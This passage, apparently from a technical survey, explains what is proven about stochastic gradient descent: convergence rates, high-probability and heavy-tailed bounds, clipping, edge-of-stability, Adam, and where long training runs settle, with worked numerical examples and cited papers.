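η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), where the bound becomes 2σ√(2ΔL/T)

provided this η is no larger than 1/L. Take L = 10, Δ = 2, σ² = 1 and a million steps. The best step size is about 0.00063, each term is about 0.0063, and the bound is about 0.013. At the largest step size the theorem allows, η = 0.1, the bound is about 1. Nobody knows L, Δ or σ in advance for a real network, but the rate tolerates bad guesses. Ghadimi and Lan show that overestimating L by a factor of up to √T, which is 1,000 here, still leaves a bound that falls as 1/√T.

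At that rate, bringing the bound down to a level τ takes 8ΔLσ²/τ² steps, so halving the bound on the squared gradient takes four times as many steps. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) constructs problems on which every method that uses such gradients needs a number of steps proportional to ΔLσ²/τ², so no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in general. These problems have very many parameters, and the noise hides the one coordinate that the algorithm needs to discover next. A faster rate is possible if the stochastic gradients change smoothly with θ on average and the algorithm can compare two parameter settings on the same random draw.

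### What a small gradient leaves open

An average squared gradient of 0.013 corresponds to a typical gradient length of about 0.11. The bound applies to the average over the whole run, so the gradient at the final parameters may be larger. Ghadimi and Lan avoid this problem by stopping at a randomly chosen step, whose expected squared gradient equals the average, but practitioners usually keep the last parameters. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* (2023) comes closer to that practice by bounding the best step within a fixed final fraction of the run, also at order 1/√T. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, the best step of the whole run has an expected squared gradient of order log T/√T, according to *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026).

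Even at the right step, a small gradient reveals little about the loss. The function log(1 + θ²) has its minimum, 0, at θ = 0. At θ = 1,000 its gradient is only 0.002, but the loss there is 13.8. The gradient is also small at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. Arjevani and colleagues explain that theorists accept such a weak target because, for general non-convex functions, finding an approximate global minimum is intractable, and so is checking whether a given point is a local minimum.

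Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that the standard results for SGD guarantee local minimality at best. They find that the expected time to reach a global minimum can grow exponentially in 1/η, where η is the step size. The run's long-run distribution describes where it spends its time before then.

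The theorem does not describe the trained model's behaviour. F is an average over the training data, and two networks with equally small gradients can give different labels to a particular image. To know whether x = 1.8 stays positive, a user needs θ, or at least a region that contains it.

### From the average run to a single run

After 100 steps, the threshold's expected squared distance from 1 is 0.0263. Markov's inequality then limits the probability that θ has reached 1.8 to 0.0263/0.8², or about 4.1%. Hoeffding's inequality lowers this limit to about 0.23% by using the fact that no training point is more than 1 from the mean.

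The same contrast appears in the general theorem. Markov's inequality divides the bound of 0.013 by the failure probability δ, which gives 1.3 for δ = 1%. To get back to 0.013 at that confidence, the expected value would have to be 100 times smaller. At the 1/√T rate, this takes 10,000 times as many steps, or ten billion instead of a million.

Ghadimi and Lan propose several shorter runs instead. By Markov's inequality, each run has at least an even chance of ending with a squared gradient no more than twice the bound. The chance that eight independent runs all exceed that level is therefore at most 1 in 256. The algorithm then estimates the gradient at each run's endpoint from fresh samples and keeps the endpoint with the smallest estimate. If only the variance of the noise is bounded, the number of samples for this second stage still grows in proportion to 1/δ, apart from logarithms. If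 the noise has light tails, it grows only with a power of log(1/δ).

Noise is light-tailed, or sub-Gaussian with parameter B, if the average of exp(‖gₜ − ∇F(θₜ)‖²/B²) is at most e. Errors much larger than B are then extremely rare: the probability of one above 4B is less than one in three million. Under this assumption a single run is enough. Armacki, Bajović and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization*, restate a 2023 result by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues for step sizes of 1/(L√t). With probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest squared gradient in t steps is at most

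[2ΔL + 3B²(1 + log t) + 12B² log(1/δ)]/√t

The table compares this with Markov's inequality for the same L, Δ and number of steps, with σ = B = 1.

| Allowed failure probability | Markov's inequality | Light-tailed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.025 | 0.093 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12,600 | 0.25 |

The light-tailed bound has larger constants, so it is worse when a failure rate of one half is acceptable, but it is far better for anyone who can do only one run.

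### Clipping when the noise has heavy tails

If the noise is heavy-tailed, rare errors can be so large that they dominate the average. The usual assumption is only that the p-th moment, the average of ‖gₜ − ∇F(θₜ)‖ᵖ, is finite for some p between 1 and 2. When p is below 2, the variance can be infinite, and if it is, so is the noise term in the bound derived above.

Clipping limits the damage. Before each step, the algorithm replaces g by

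min(1, γ/‖g‖) g

which leaves the direction alone and cuts the length to at most γ. A gradient of length 50 with γ = 1 and η = 0.01 then moves the parameters by 0.01 instead of 0.5. (The same cap also limits how far one poisoned example can push them.)

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose a gradient is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. Clipping at 10 lowers the mean to 0.1, so SGD moves at a tenth of the correct average speed. A higher threshold reduces the bias but lets more noise through. The proofs balance bias against noise by slowly raising the threshold γ during the run. Armacki and colleagues note that in practice, developers of large language models clip at a small constant.

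With a suitable threshold, earlier work on clipped SGD gives a high-probability bound on the smallest squared gradient that grows with log(1/δ) and falls, apart from further logarithms, as

t^(−2(p − 1)/(3p − 2))

For p = 2 this is the familiar 1/√t, and for p = 1.5 it is t^(−0.4). The exponent goes to zero as p approaches 1.

Armacki and colleagues instead fix a level τ and study the probability that the squared gradient norm stays above τ throughout a run of t steps. Their theorems hold in the limit of large t and assume that F is L-smooth and bounded below, that its gradients have norm at most G, and that training starts from a fixed point. For plain SGD, they also assume that the noise has norm at most M, while for clipped SGD they assume only that the noise has a finite p-th moment.

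| Method and noise | Failure probability implied by earlier bounds | Failure probability in the 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, light-tailed (earlier) or bounded (2026) | exp(−c√t) | exp(−ct/log t) |
| Clipped SGD, p = 2 | exp(−c√t), up to logarithms | exp(−ct/log² t) |
| Clipped SGD, p below 2 | exp(−ct^(β/2)), up to logarithms | exp(−ct^β/log t) |

Here β = 4(p − 1)/(3p − 2), and c is a positive constant that differs from entry to entry. Armacki and colleagues also construct a problem on which the failure probability of either method falls no faster than exp(−ct), so the new rates are nearly the best possible for SGD and for clipped SGD with p = 2.

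The constants matter at realistic run lengths. For plain SGD, the new exponent is τ²t/(24M²G² log t), and the leading part of the old one is τ√t/(12B²). With τ = 0.0126 and M = G = B = 1, the new exponent is smaller than the old one until about six million steps, where both are about 2.6. At 100 million steps, the new exponent is about 36 and the old one about 11. This comparison ignores lower-order terms, which the new theorem does not specify, so the theorem describes very long runs and does not give a failure probability for any particular run.

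### What convexity adds

A convex loss has no poor local minima, and theorems can bound the loss itself. Ghadimi and Lan show that, with the best constant step size, the expected excess loss at a randomly chosen step is at most

LD²/T + 2Dσ/√T

where D is the initial distance from a minimum. With L = 10, D = σ = 1 and a million steps, this is about 0.002. Smoothness becomes optional too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012) bounds the expected excess loss of the final parameters by a multiple of log T/√T for convex functions that may have kinks.

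A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, has a single minimum, so one can also prove where training is likely to end up. Bajovic, Jakovetic and Kar (2022), in *Large deviations rates for stochastic gradient descent with strongly convex functions*, prove that for light-tailed noise and step sizes proportional to 1/t, the probability that the parameters are more than any fixed distance from the minimum falls exponentially with the number of steps. The threshold example is strongly convex, which is why so much about it can be calculated. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so these results apply to simpler models or to the region around a minimum.

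### The edge of stability

Smoothness with η ≤ 1/L is the assumption that measurements contradict most directly. On a parabola with curvature a, an exact gradient step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the parameters jump back and forth across the minimum and land further away each time. For η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. At a curvature of 21, the distance from the minimum grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps.

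The curvature of a network's loss depends on the direction and changes as training moves the parameters. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradients and tracked the largest curvature in any direction. It typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

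The curvature of an L-smooth loss is at most L, so the condition η ≤ 1/L limits the curvature to 1/η, half the measured value of 2/η. At the measured value, the factor 1 − Lη/2 in the derivation is zero and the proof no longer guarantees progress, although the networks continued to improve. Reducing η may not help, because the curvature can then rise to the new, higher value of 2/η. With small batches the curvature usually settles at a lower value, so the conflict between the condition and the measurements is clearest for full-batch training.

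Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, argue that training doesn't diverge because the curvature changes with the parameters. In a simplified model with two parameters, the loss is ½a(y)x², where x is the position along the steep direction and y controls the curvature a(y). A gradient step changes y by −½ηa′(y)x², which lowers a(y). As the oscillations in x grow, each step lowers the curvature more, until the oscillations die down and the curvature can rise again. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over the oscillations and derive an equation for the smoother path that remains. Its predictions match their experiments closely, but the derivation is informal and gives no worst-case guarantee like the gradient bound.

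Defenders of the classical theory can weaken smoothness in two ways. The proof uses it only along the segments between successive parameter settings, so steep regions that a run never visits do no harm. It is also possible to let the permitted curvature grow with the gradient:

curvature at θ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(θ)‖

The function θ⁴ satisfies this condition with L₀ = 12 and L₁ = 3, even though no single L bounds its curvature, 12θ². *Near-Optimal Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization under Generalized Smoothness* (2023) proves that a method with momentum converges in expectation under an assumption of this kind, and also allows the noise to grow with the gradient.

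Both changes allow many more loss functions, but neither covers training at the edge of stability. The excess curvature there occurs along the path of the run and persists even when the gradient is fairly small. A proof that requires every step to lower the expected loss, apart from noise, cannot apply to a run whose loss regularly rises even without noise.

### Noise and shuffling in practice

A constant limit σ² on the variance describes minibatch noise only crudely. In *A Robust Control Framework for Stochastic Neural Network Training*, Bao, Simpson-Porco and Grosse cite theory and experiments in which the noise scales with the training loss. If a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, and so is the noise. The standard bound remains valid as long as σ² is at least the largest variance during the run, but it can greatly overstate the noise floor near the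 end. The expected smoothness assumption in *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Nonconvex Convergence of SGD* fits this pattern better because it lets the size of the stochastic gradients depend on the current loss. If some labels are wrong, though, the noise persists no matter how well the network has trained.

Evidence that gradient noise is heavy-tailed is mixed. Armacki and colleagues cite several studies that report heavy-tailed noise across network types and datasets. One of these, *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2020), found heavy tails when training the language model BERT but well-concentrated noise when training an image classifier on ImageNet. A finite dataset cannot produce infinite variance at any fixed θ, since the stochastic gradient takes only finitely many values there. Heavy-tailed theory is still useful when σ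 is so much larger than the typical error that bounds based on σ become vacuous.

Unbiased draws are also rare in practice. The usual procedure, as Bao and colleagues describe it, is to shuffle the data and go through it in order. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 1, 2 and the first three points in a pass are 2, 0 and 1. The fourth must then be 1, so its gradient is not an unbiased estimate given the earlier points.

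Shuffling makes this run more predictable because every point appears exactly once per pass and only the order varies. With η = 0.1, the standard deviation of the threshold across seeds is 0.122 after four independent draws and 0.017 after one shuffled pass. If the data are shuffled only once and every pass repeats that order, the threshold at the end of each pass can converge to the wrong value. With the order 0, 1, 1, 2, it converges to 1.079 instead of 1, and with the reverse order it converges to 0.921. The error shrinks with η, but averaging the results of many passes does not remove it.

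### Adam

Most large networks train with Adam or a variant of it instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and scales each parameter's step by the first average divided by the square root of the second. This ratio is not an unbiased estimate of the gradient, so the derivation above does not apply. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) gives a simple convex problem on which Adam converges to the worst available point. *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (Li, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie, 2023) proves that, with suitable settings, Adam reaches small gradients at the same 1/√T rate as SGD. The proof allows the curvature to grow with the gradient, and it shows that the gradients stay bounded during the run instead of assuming so.

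Hu and colleagues tested whether the idea of a noise floor, as used for SGD, is useful for Adam-type training. They trained an image generator with 675 million parameters using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and compared ways to reduce the noise. The standard recipe keeps η constant and evaluates an exponential moving average (EMA) of the parameters. In the threshold example, an EMA that keeps 99% of its old value at each step would cut the long-run variance from 0.026 to 0.0023. The EMA does not in general remove the error in the mean, because the underlying run still takes the same steps.

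Adding a late decay of η to the EMA improved image quality from four of five starting points and made it slightly worse from the fifth. This combination kept the parameters steadiest but slowed further progress, which is the trade-off between the two terms of the bound. Schedule-Free AdamW, which keeps a constant base step size and averages over a growing stretch of the run, gave better results. At 800,000 steps it lowered the FID score, a distance between generated and real images, from 2.08 to 1.87.

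Schedule-Free remained stable at a base step size of 0.0004, four times that of the standard recipe. In the control run, ordinary AdamW at the same step size stopped producing valid numbers after about 218,700 steps. A condition such as η ≤ 1/L depends only on the loss, so it cannot explain why one algorithm was stable at this step size and the other was not.

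## What is proved about where a long training run ends up?

The long-run behaviour of SGD depends mainly on its step sizes. If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the parameters converge with probability one to a set of critical points. If the step size stays constant, which is more common in machine learning, the parameters usually keep moving, and theorems describe how much time the parameters spend in each region.

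### Step sizes that shrink

In the threshold example, suppose step t has size 1/t. The first step moves θ to the first draw, the second moves it halfway to the second draw, and after t steps θ is the average of all t draws. By the law of large numbers, θ converges to 1 with probability one. After 10,000 steps, its standard deviation across seeds is 0.007.

The step sizes in this schedule add up to infinity, since otherwise the run could stop short of its destination. They also shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The classical condition for this is that their squares have a finite sum.

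Training can meet both requirements and still be too slow to be useful. Steps of size 0.1/t satisfy them, but if θ starts at 0, its expected value after a million steps is only 0.76. *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the limiting distribution of the whole path for steps of size c/t, provided c is larger than 1 divided by the smallest curvature at the minimum, which means c above 1 in the example. Someone training a neural network rarely knows that curvature in advance.

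Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses under four conditions:

- The loss is smooth, and its gradient never exceeds some fixed length.
- The region where the loss is below any given level is bounded (except for levels above the loss's upper limit), and so is the region where the gradient is nearly zero.
- The gradient noise averages zero and has a finite q-th moment for some q of at least 2.
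- Step t has a size proportional to 1/tʳ, where r is above 2/(q + 2) and at most 1.

With probability one, the run then converges to a connected set of critical points that all have the same loss. This set may be a single point or the whole floor of a valley, in which case the parameters need not settle at one place. The result requires r above 1/2 if the noise has only a finite variance, and r above 0 if the noise is bounded.

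The proof compares SGD with gradient flow, the continuous path that always moves straight downhill, and measures time by adding up the step sizes. With steps of size 1/t, one unit of this time takes about 1,700 steps starting from step 1,000 and 1.7 million starting from step 1,000,000. Later units contain more and smaller steps, so the errors average out and the run follows the flow more and more closely. The flow lowers the loss everywhere except at critical points, so the run can settle only at those points. The hard part is ruling out runs whose parameters grow without bound, which many earlier proofs assumed could not happen.

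Critical points include saddles, where training should not stop. The function x² − y² has one at the origin. With step size η = 0.1, each exact gradient step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. A run that starts with y = 0 converges to the saddle if there is no noise, but noise soon moves y away from zero, and a displacement of 0.001 grows to 1 in 38 steps.

A strict saddle is a critical point with negative curvature in at least one direction. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that SGD with shrinking steps has zero probability of converging to a connected set of strict saddles, wherever it starts. The proof assumes the noise is bounded and pushes by at least some fixed amount, on average, in every direction. Earlier results either covered only isolated saddles with no flat directions or allowed a small probability of failure. The theorem does not cover saddles without negative curvature, such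 as the one at the origin of x² + y³, and it gives no limit on how long a run can stay near a saddle before leaving.

Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the expected squared distance to the minimum falls as 1/tʳ for runs that start and stay close to it. This favours r = 1 at the end of training, but a run that shrinks its steps too early moves slowly and may stop at a poor minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the step size constant for most of the run and shrinking it at the end. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 this way, the final phase lowered the training loss from every checkpoint they tried.

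Which minimum a run reaches depends on the starting point and the seed, and these results don't determine it. Azizian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no result giving the probability of reaching each minimum when the step size shrinks during training.

### Step sizes that stay constant

With η = 0.1, the threshold never settles, because every new draw moves it. Its distribution does settle, and its mean m and variance v follow from the update rule

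θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

If θ already has this long-run distribution, so does θ′. The draw z is independent of θ, with mean 1 and variance σ² = 0.5, which gives

m = (1 − η)m + η and v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ²

The solutions are m = 1 and

v = ησ²/(2 − η)

For η = 0.1, the long-run variance is 0.026 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Both are already practically at these values after 100 steps, when less than 0.003% of the starting point's influence remains. Halving η roughly halves the variance.

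The variance alone is a poor guide to rare events. For example, the test point x = 1.8 loses its positive label whenever θ is above 1.8. A normal distribution with this mean and variance would put θ there in about 400 steps per billion. The true share is only about 5 per billion, because no draw exceeds 2 and θ gets that high only after many high draws close together.

*Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (Seo, 2026) proves that the long-run distribution around a minimum is approximately normal for bounded noise of a certain kind, even when successive errors depend on each other. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) shows that a minimum flatter than a parabola produces larger fluctuations, which are generally not normal. For a loss like θ⁴ with normal noise and step size η, the fluctuations are of order η^(1/4) instead of √η. When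 η = 0.0001, η^(1/4) is 0.1 and √η is 0.01. Neither result establishes how a run divides its time between separate minima.

### The cost of moving uphill

A run can leave a minimum only if the noise pushes it uphill for many steps. Azizian and colleagues estimate how often this happens with the theory of large deviations, which deals with events whose probability shrinks exponentially. They assign each path through parameter space a cost, known as its action, and prove that for small η the probability that SGD stays close to the path is roughly

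exp(−cost/η)

If the noise is normal with variance σ² in every coordinate, the cost of a path γ is

∫ ‖γ̇ + ∇F(γ)‖²/(2σ²) dt

where γ̇ is the velocity along the path. (In the general theorems about finite runs, σ² limited the squared length of the whole error, but here it is the variance of one coordinate.) A path that follows the negative gradient has zero cost. The cheapest way up a slope is to retrace the downhill path in reverse, so γ̇ = ∇F and the expression inside the integral becomes 2‖∇F‖²/σ². The loss rises at rate ‖∇F‖² along this path, so the total cost is

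2 × (rise in loss)/σ²

For the threshold's rise from 1 to 1.8, this formula gives 1.28. Using the actual draws instead of normal noise gives 1.78, which accounts for most of the gap between the two shares calculated above.

Suppose a loss has two minima, A at height 0 and B at height 0.5, with a saddle C between them at height 1, and that σ² = 1. Climbing from A to C has weight 2, climbing from B to C has weight 1, and descending has weight 0. The energy of a critical point is the smallest total weight of a set of moves that gives a path to it from every other critical point. For A, the moves are B to C and C to A, so its energy is 1. The energy of B is 2, and that of C, which requires both climbs, is 3.

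The long-run share of time near each point is roughly proportional to exp(−energy/η), where η is the step size. At η = 0.1, the run spends about exp(10), or 22,000, times as long near A as near B. At η = 0.2, the ratio is only about 150. This formula has the same form as the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution in physics, which gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy, with the step size in place of the temperature.

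### Four results about the long run

Azizian and colleagues prove the results below for SGD with a sufficiently small constant step size. A critical component is a connected set of critical points, and each c is a positive constant that depends on the distance that counts as "near".

1. The run spends all but a share exp(−c/η) of its time near critical points. This is much sharper than what the gradient-norm bound implies.
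2. Its time near each critical component is proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is the component's energy, up to a small error in E.
3. For every component of saddles or local maxima, there is a component of local minima where the run spends exponentially more time.
4. The run spends all but a share exp(−c/η) of its time near the components with the lowest energy.

When the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere, E equals 2F/σ² plus a constant, so the point with the lowest loss also has the lowest energy. Otherwise, a point with higher loss may have the lowest energy. Suppose that σ² is still 1 on A's side of the saddle but 0.25 on B's side, with a smooth change between them. The barrier to leaving A is still 2, but the barrier to leaving B is now 2 × 0.5/0.25 = 4. The energy of A becomes 4, while that of B stays at 2. At η = 0.1, the run spends about exp(20), or 485 million, times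 as long near B as near A, even though A has the lower loss.

If the noise variance scales with the loss, as in some deep networks, so that σ² = kF in one dimension, the cost of a climb becomes

(2/k) log(F_top/F_bottom)

The effective barrier is then 9.2/k for a climb from a loss of 0.01 to a loss of 1, and 13.8/k for a climb from 0.001, so a minimum with a loss ten times lower has a barrier only one and a half times as high. In Azizian and colleagues' model, the noise in each direction is also proportional to the curvature there, so halving the curvature doubles the barrier. Under these conditions, the flatness of a minimum affects how much of its time the run spends there more than its depth does.

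To illustrate the theorems, they ran SGD on Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem with two parameters:

f(x, y) = (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)²

The test function has four minima, four saddles and a local maximum. Using 1,000 samples from SGD at η = 0.01 over 20,000 steps, the paper plots the observed distribution together with the predicted one and compares them visually. All four minima have a loss of exactly 0, so the simulation mainly shows that SGD concentrates near minima and is a weak test of how SGD ranks unequal minima.

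If several minima tie for the lowest energy, the theorems don't determine how the run divides its time among them, because a factor of two is within the small error allowed in E. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar, 2026) derives that each minimum's share is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the product of its curvatures, measured on the energy function, not the loss. In one dimension, tied minima with curvatures 1 and 4 would get two thirds and one third of the time. The derivation assumes that the long-run density is exactly proportional to exp(−energy/η), which is more than Azizian and colleagues prove, so the preference for flat minima among ties depends on that assumption.

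### Do overparameterized networks satisfy the assumptions?

The table compares the assumptions in the 2024 theorems with what one can expect of an overparameterized network, which has more parameters than training examples. Weight decay is a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖², and d is the number of parameters.

| Assumption | Does an overparameterized network satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The loss grows without limit as ‖θ‖ grows | Yes with weight decay. Often not without it, since scaling up one ReLU layer and scaling down the next can leave every output the same |
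| The loss is twice differentiable and L-smooth | Not with ReLU. It can be with smooth activations and normalization layers |
| There are finitely many critical components | Plausibly, since one component can be a whole surface of minima |
| The noise has positive variance in every direction, at every θ | Not from minibatch sampling alone |
| The noise is sub-Gaussian | Yes if every example's gradient is bounded. A relaxed version lets the variance grow with the loss |
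| Far from the origin, ‖∇F‖² exceeds about 28.7dσ² | Yes with weight decay and bounded noise. If the noise grows with the loss, the batch must be large |
| The noise can carry a run from any component to any other | Unclear. Bounded noise cannot carry a run up a slope that is steeper than its largest push |

Weight decay helps with several of these but conflicts with the theorem for shrinking steps, because its gradient has no upper limit.

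The requirement of noise in every direction is the most serious problem. With N examples, the errors of the individual gradients add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 dimensions. A network with more than N − 1 parameters therefore has directions with no minibatch noise. Azizian and colleagues give a regularized network as an example that fits their framework, but the condition can hold for that network only if the examples outnumber the parameters or training adds noise from another source. The saddle-avoidance theorem has the same problem because it also needs noise in every direction.

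Without weight decay, the noise also vanishes at any minimum where the network fits every training example perfectly, so a run that reaches one can stop there. This happens with the threshold θ if all four data points equal 1. Each step then multiplies the distance between θ and 1 by exactly 0.9, so θ converges even though η is constant.

This kind of convergence is well understood in the convex case. For strongly convex problems, *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) gives an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step if the noise at the solution is zero, and otherwise falls only to a noise floor. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove a result for smooth convex losses that doesn't require strong convexity. If every example is fitted perfectly at the minimum, then for any constant η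 below 2/L, the expected excess loss of the final parameters after T steps is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate, for η = 1/L, was 1/√T.

Results for non-convex losses are weaker. According to Azizian and colleagues, Wojtowytsch showed that SGD almost surely reaches the neighbourhood of a global minimum, stays there and converges if the noise vanishes at the global minimum and is strong enough everywhere else. The cost formula for noise proportional to the loss is consistent with this, because the cost of leaving a minimum becomes infinite as its loss goes to zero. But Azizian and colleagues exclude vanishing noise from their own theorems, and in 2025 they left that case to future work.

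### How long does it take to reach the lowest minimum?

The long-run shares apply only to runs that last long enough to move between minima many times. In their 2025 paper, Azizian and colleagues estimate how many steps SGD takes, on average, to come within a fixed distance of a global minimum. For small η, the expected number is roughly

exp(E/η)

E measures the obstacles between the starting point and the global minimum. The proved upper and lower bounds match up to an error in E, which can be made as small as one likes by taking η small enough. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby runs strongly enough.

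E is calculated from a graph whose nodes are the critical components. In the simple case of Gaussian noise, an edge joins two nodes if a downhill path connects them. The edge has weight zero in the downhill direction and 2/σ² times the rise in loss in the uphill direction. With a single barrier of height 1 and σ² = 1, E = 2.

| Step size η | Expected steps, roughly | Time at 1,000 steps per second |
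|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | exp(10) = 22,000 | 22 seconds |
| 0.1 | exp(20) = 485 million | 5.6 days |
| 0.05 | exp(40) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 million years |

The estimate omits factors that grow more slowly than an exponential, so these times are only orders of magnitude. Even so, a smaller step size concentrates the long-run distribution more tightly on the best region, but training also takes longer to approach that distribution.

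The obstacle that determines E can lie off the direct route to the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues tested their formula on a modified three-hump camel function, another standard problem with two parameters. It has three minima in a chain, with a saddle between each pair of neighbours. The global minimum is at one end, and the runs started near the middle one. Some runs crossed directly to the global minimum, while others first fell into the minimum at the far end, which is deeper than the middle one and harder to leave. These detours dominate the average, so E depends on the climb from the bottom of the far minimum to the saddle between the middle and global minima.

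They did 500 runs at each step size with normal noise. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time against 1/η had an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), and a line with its slope fixed by the theory had an R² of 0.97. This is good evidence for the exponent, though the setting was built to match the assumptions. The times also formed two groups, which roughly correspond to the direct route and the detour, so the average described neither well.

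If all of a loss's local minima are global, E = 0 and the expected time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions, networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number of training examples N have such a loss. They also cite work showing that layers of width about √N can make the remaining local minima arbitrarily shallow. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, these widths are 50,000 and about 224.

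These proofs can be combined with the time estimate only if training adds noise beyond minibatch sampling. The estimate assumes noise in every direction, which minibatch sampling cannot supply because a network with a hidden layer of width N has more than N parameters. Without added noise, the theorem does not cover the networks with the most favourable losses.

Training can also move between regions without a rare run of noise. Athreya and colleagues study memorization, in which an image generator returns almost the same images for long stretches during training. In their model, some parameters change much more slowly than others, and their drift shifts the minimum that the fast parameters follow. The resulting jumps are intermittent but not exponentially rare. This highly simplified model shows that memorization can arise this way, but not that it does in real generators.

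### Diffusions and Langevin dynamics

Before the large-deviations results, researchers usually studied the long run through a continuous random process. A diffusion approximation replaces the steps of SGD with

dθ = −∇F(θ) dt + √η σ dW

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Azizian and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the proof that the difference between SGD and such a process vanishes as η goes to zero, over any fixed stretch of time t. A stretch of length 10 is only 100 steps at η = 0.1, whereas crossing the barrier in the table takes about 485 million. As η shrinks, the diffusion needs exponentially longer to reach its long-run distribution, so the guarantee expires too early. The approximation is still useful for local questions, such as how a run behaves near a valley of minima.

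Langevin dynamics adds artificial normal noise to each gradient step. If this noise has variance 2η/β in every coordinate, the long-run density is close to exp(−βF), up to a constant factor, when η is small enough for the chosen β. Raginsky and colleagues proved this for a version that also uses stochastic gradients. Ordinary SGD with normal noise has variance η²σ² per step, which corresponds to

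β = 2/(ησ²)

With this β, the density becomes exp(−2F/(ησ²)), the same formula that the large-deviations theory gives for uniform normal noise.

The proof does not carry over, though, because its error bounds grow exponentially with β and become vacuous when β is proportional to 1/η. Athreya and colleagues also warn against treating SGD as Langevin dynamics with a fixed β, since the noise per step is proportional to η in SGD and to √η in Langevin dynamics. At η = 0.0001, the Langevin noise is 100 times the SGD noise, apart from constants.

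### Very wide networks

Theorems about very wide networks take a different approach, because they show that training reaches a global minimum without ever having to cross a barrier. Let r be the vector of errors that a network makes on its N training examples. For squared loss and exact gradients, one small step changes it approximately to

(I − ηK)r

The neural tangent kernel is the N × N matrix K whose entries are the inner products of the output's parameter gradients at two examples. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is λ > 0 and η is small enough, every step multiplies the error by at most 1 − ηλ. For λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, less than 0.6% of the error remains after 100 steps.

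K normally changes as the parameters move. But in a sufficiently wide network with random initial parameters, each parameter needs to move so little that K stays almost constant, and the error shrinks to zero. Extensions to SGD must also bound the minibatch noise, which disappears as the fit becomes perfect. The probability in these theorems comes mainly from the random initial parameters.

The required widths are large. Azizian and colleagues cite results that need a width of order N² for standard Gaussian initialization, or of order N with extra structure, such as a special initialization. For CIFAR-10, N² is 2.5 billion. The theory also describes a limited kind of learning, often called lazy training, in which K stays almost constant and the network mostly reweights the features it had at random initialization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that such theorems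 may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning, the process by which a network develops new internal representations of its data.

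## Does either guarantee imply the other?

Neither guarantee implies the other. The threshold example shows that a robustness certificate does not imply that training has come near a critical point. Before training, θ = 0 and the label of x = 1.8 stays positive for every ε below 1.8. Training to θ = 1 cuts that radius to 0.8. The untrained model therefore has the stronger certificate, although the gradient of its average loss is −1, so it is not near a critical point. Similarly, a classifier that labels every input positive has a certificate at every radius even though it has learned nothing.

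Whether convergence implies robustness is harder to settle than the converse, because convergence could in principle also produce a robust network. An overparameterized network can fit its training data with many parameter settings, only some of which are robust. Whether a convergent run ends in a robust one depends on the implicit bias of training, meaning which of these settings training tends to reach.

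### Which solution does training pick?

The best-understood case is classification with labels y = ±1 and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x; θ))). This loss is never zero, and once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the parameters lowers it further. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

Convergence implies robustness for a linear classifier when a straight boundary can separate its training data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, credits Soudry and colleagues with proving that gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, converges in this case to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. No other linear classifier has a larger certified ℓ2 radius on its worst training example.

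For neural networks the known result is weaker. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a positive number a multiplies the output by a fixed power of a. Two-layer ReLU networks qualify. If gradient flow reaches a point where every training example has the right label by a sufficient margin, its direction converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

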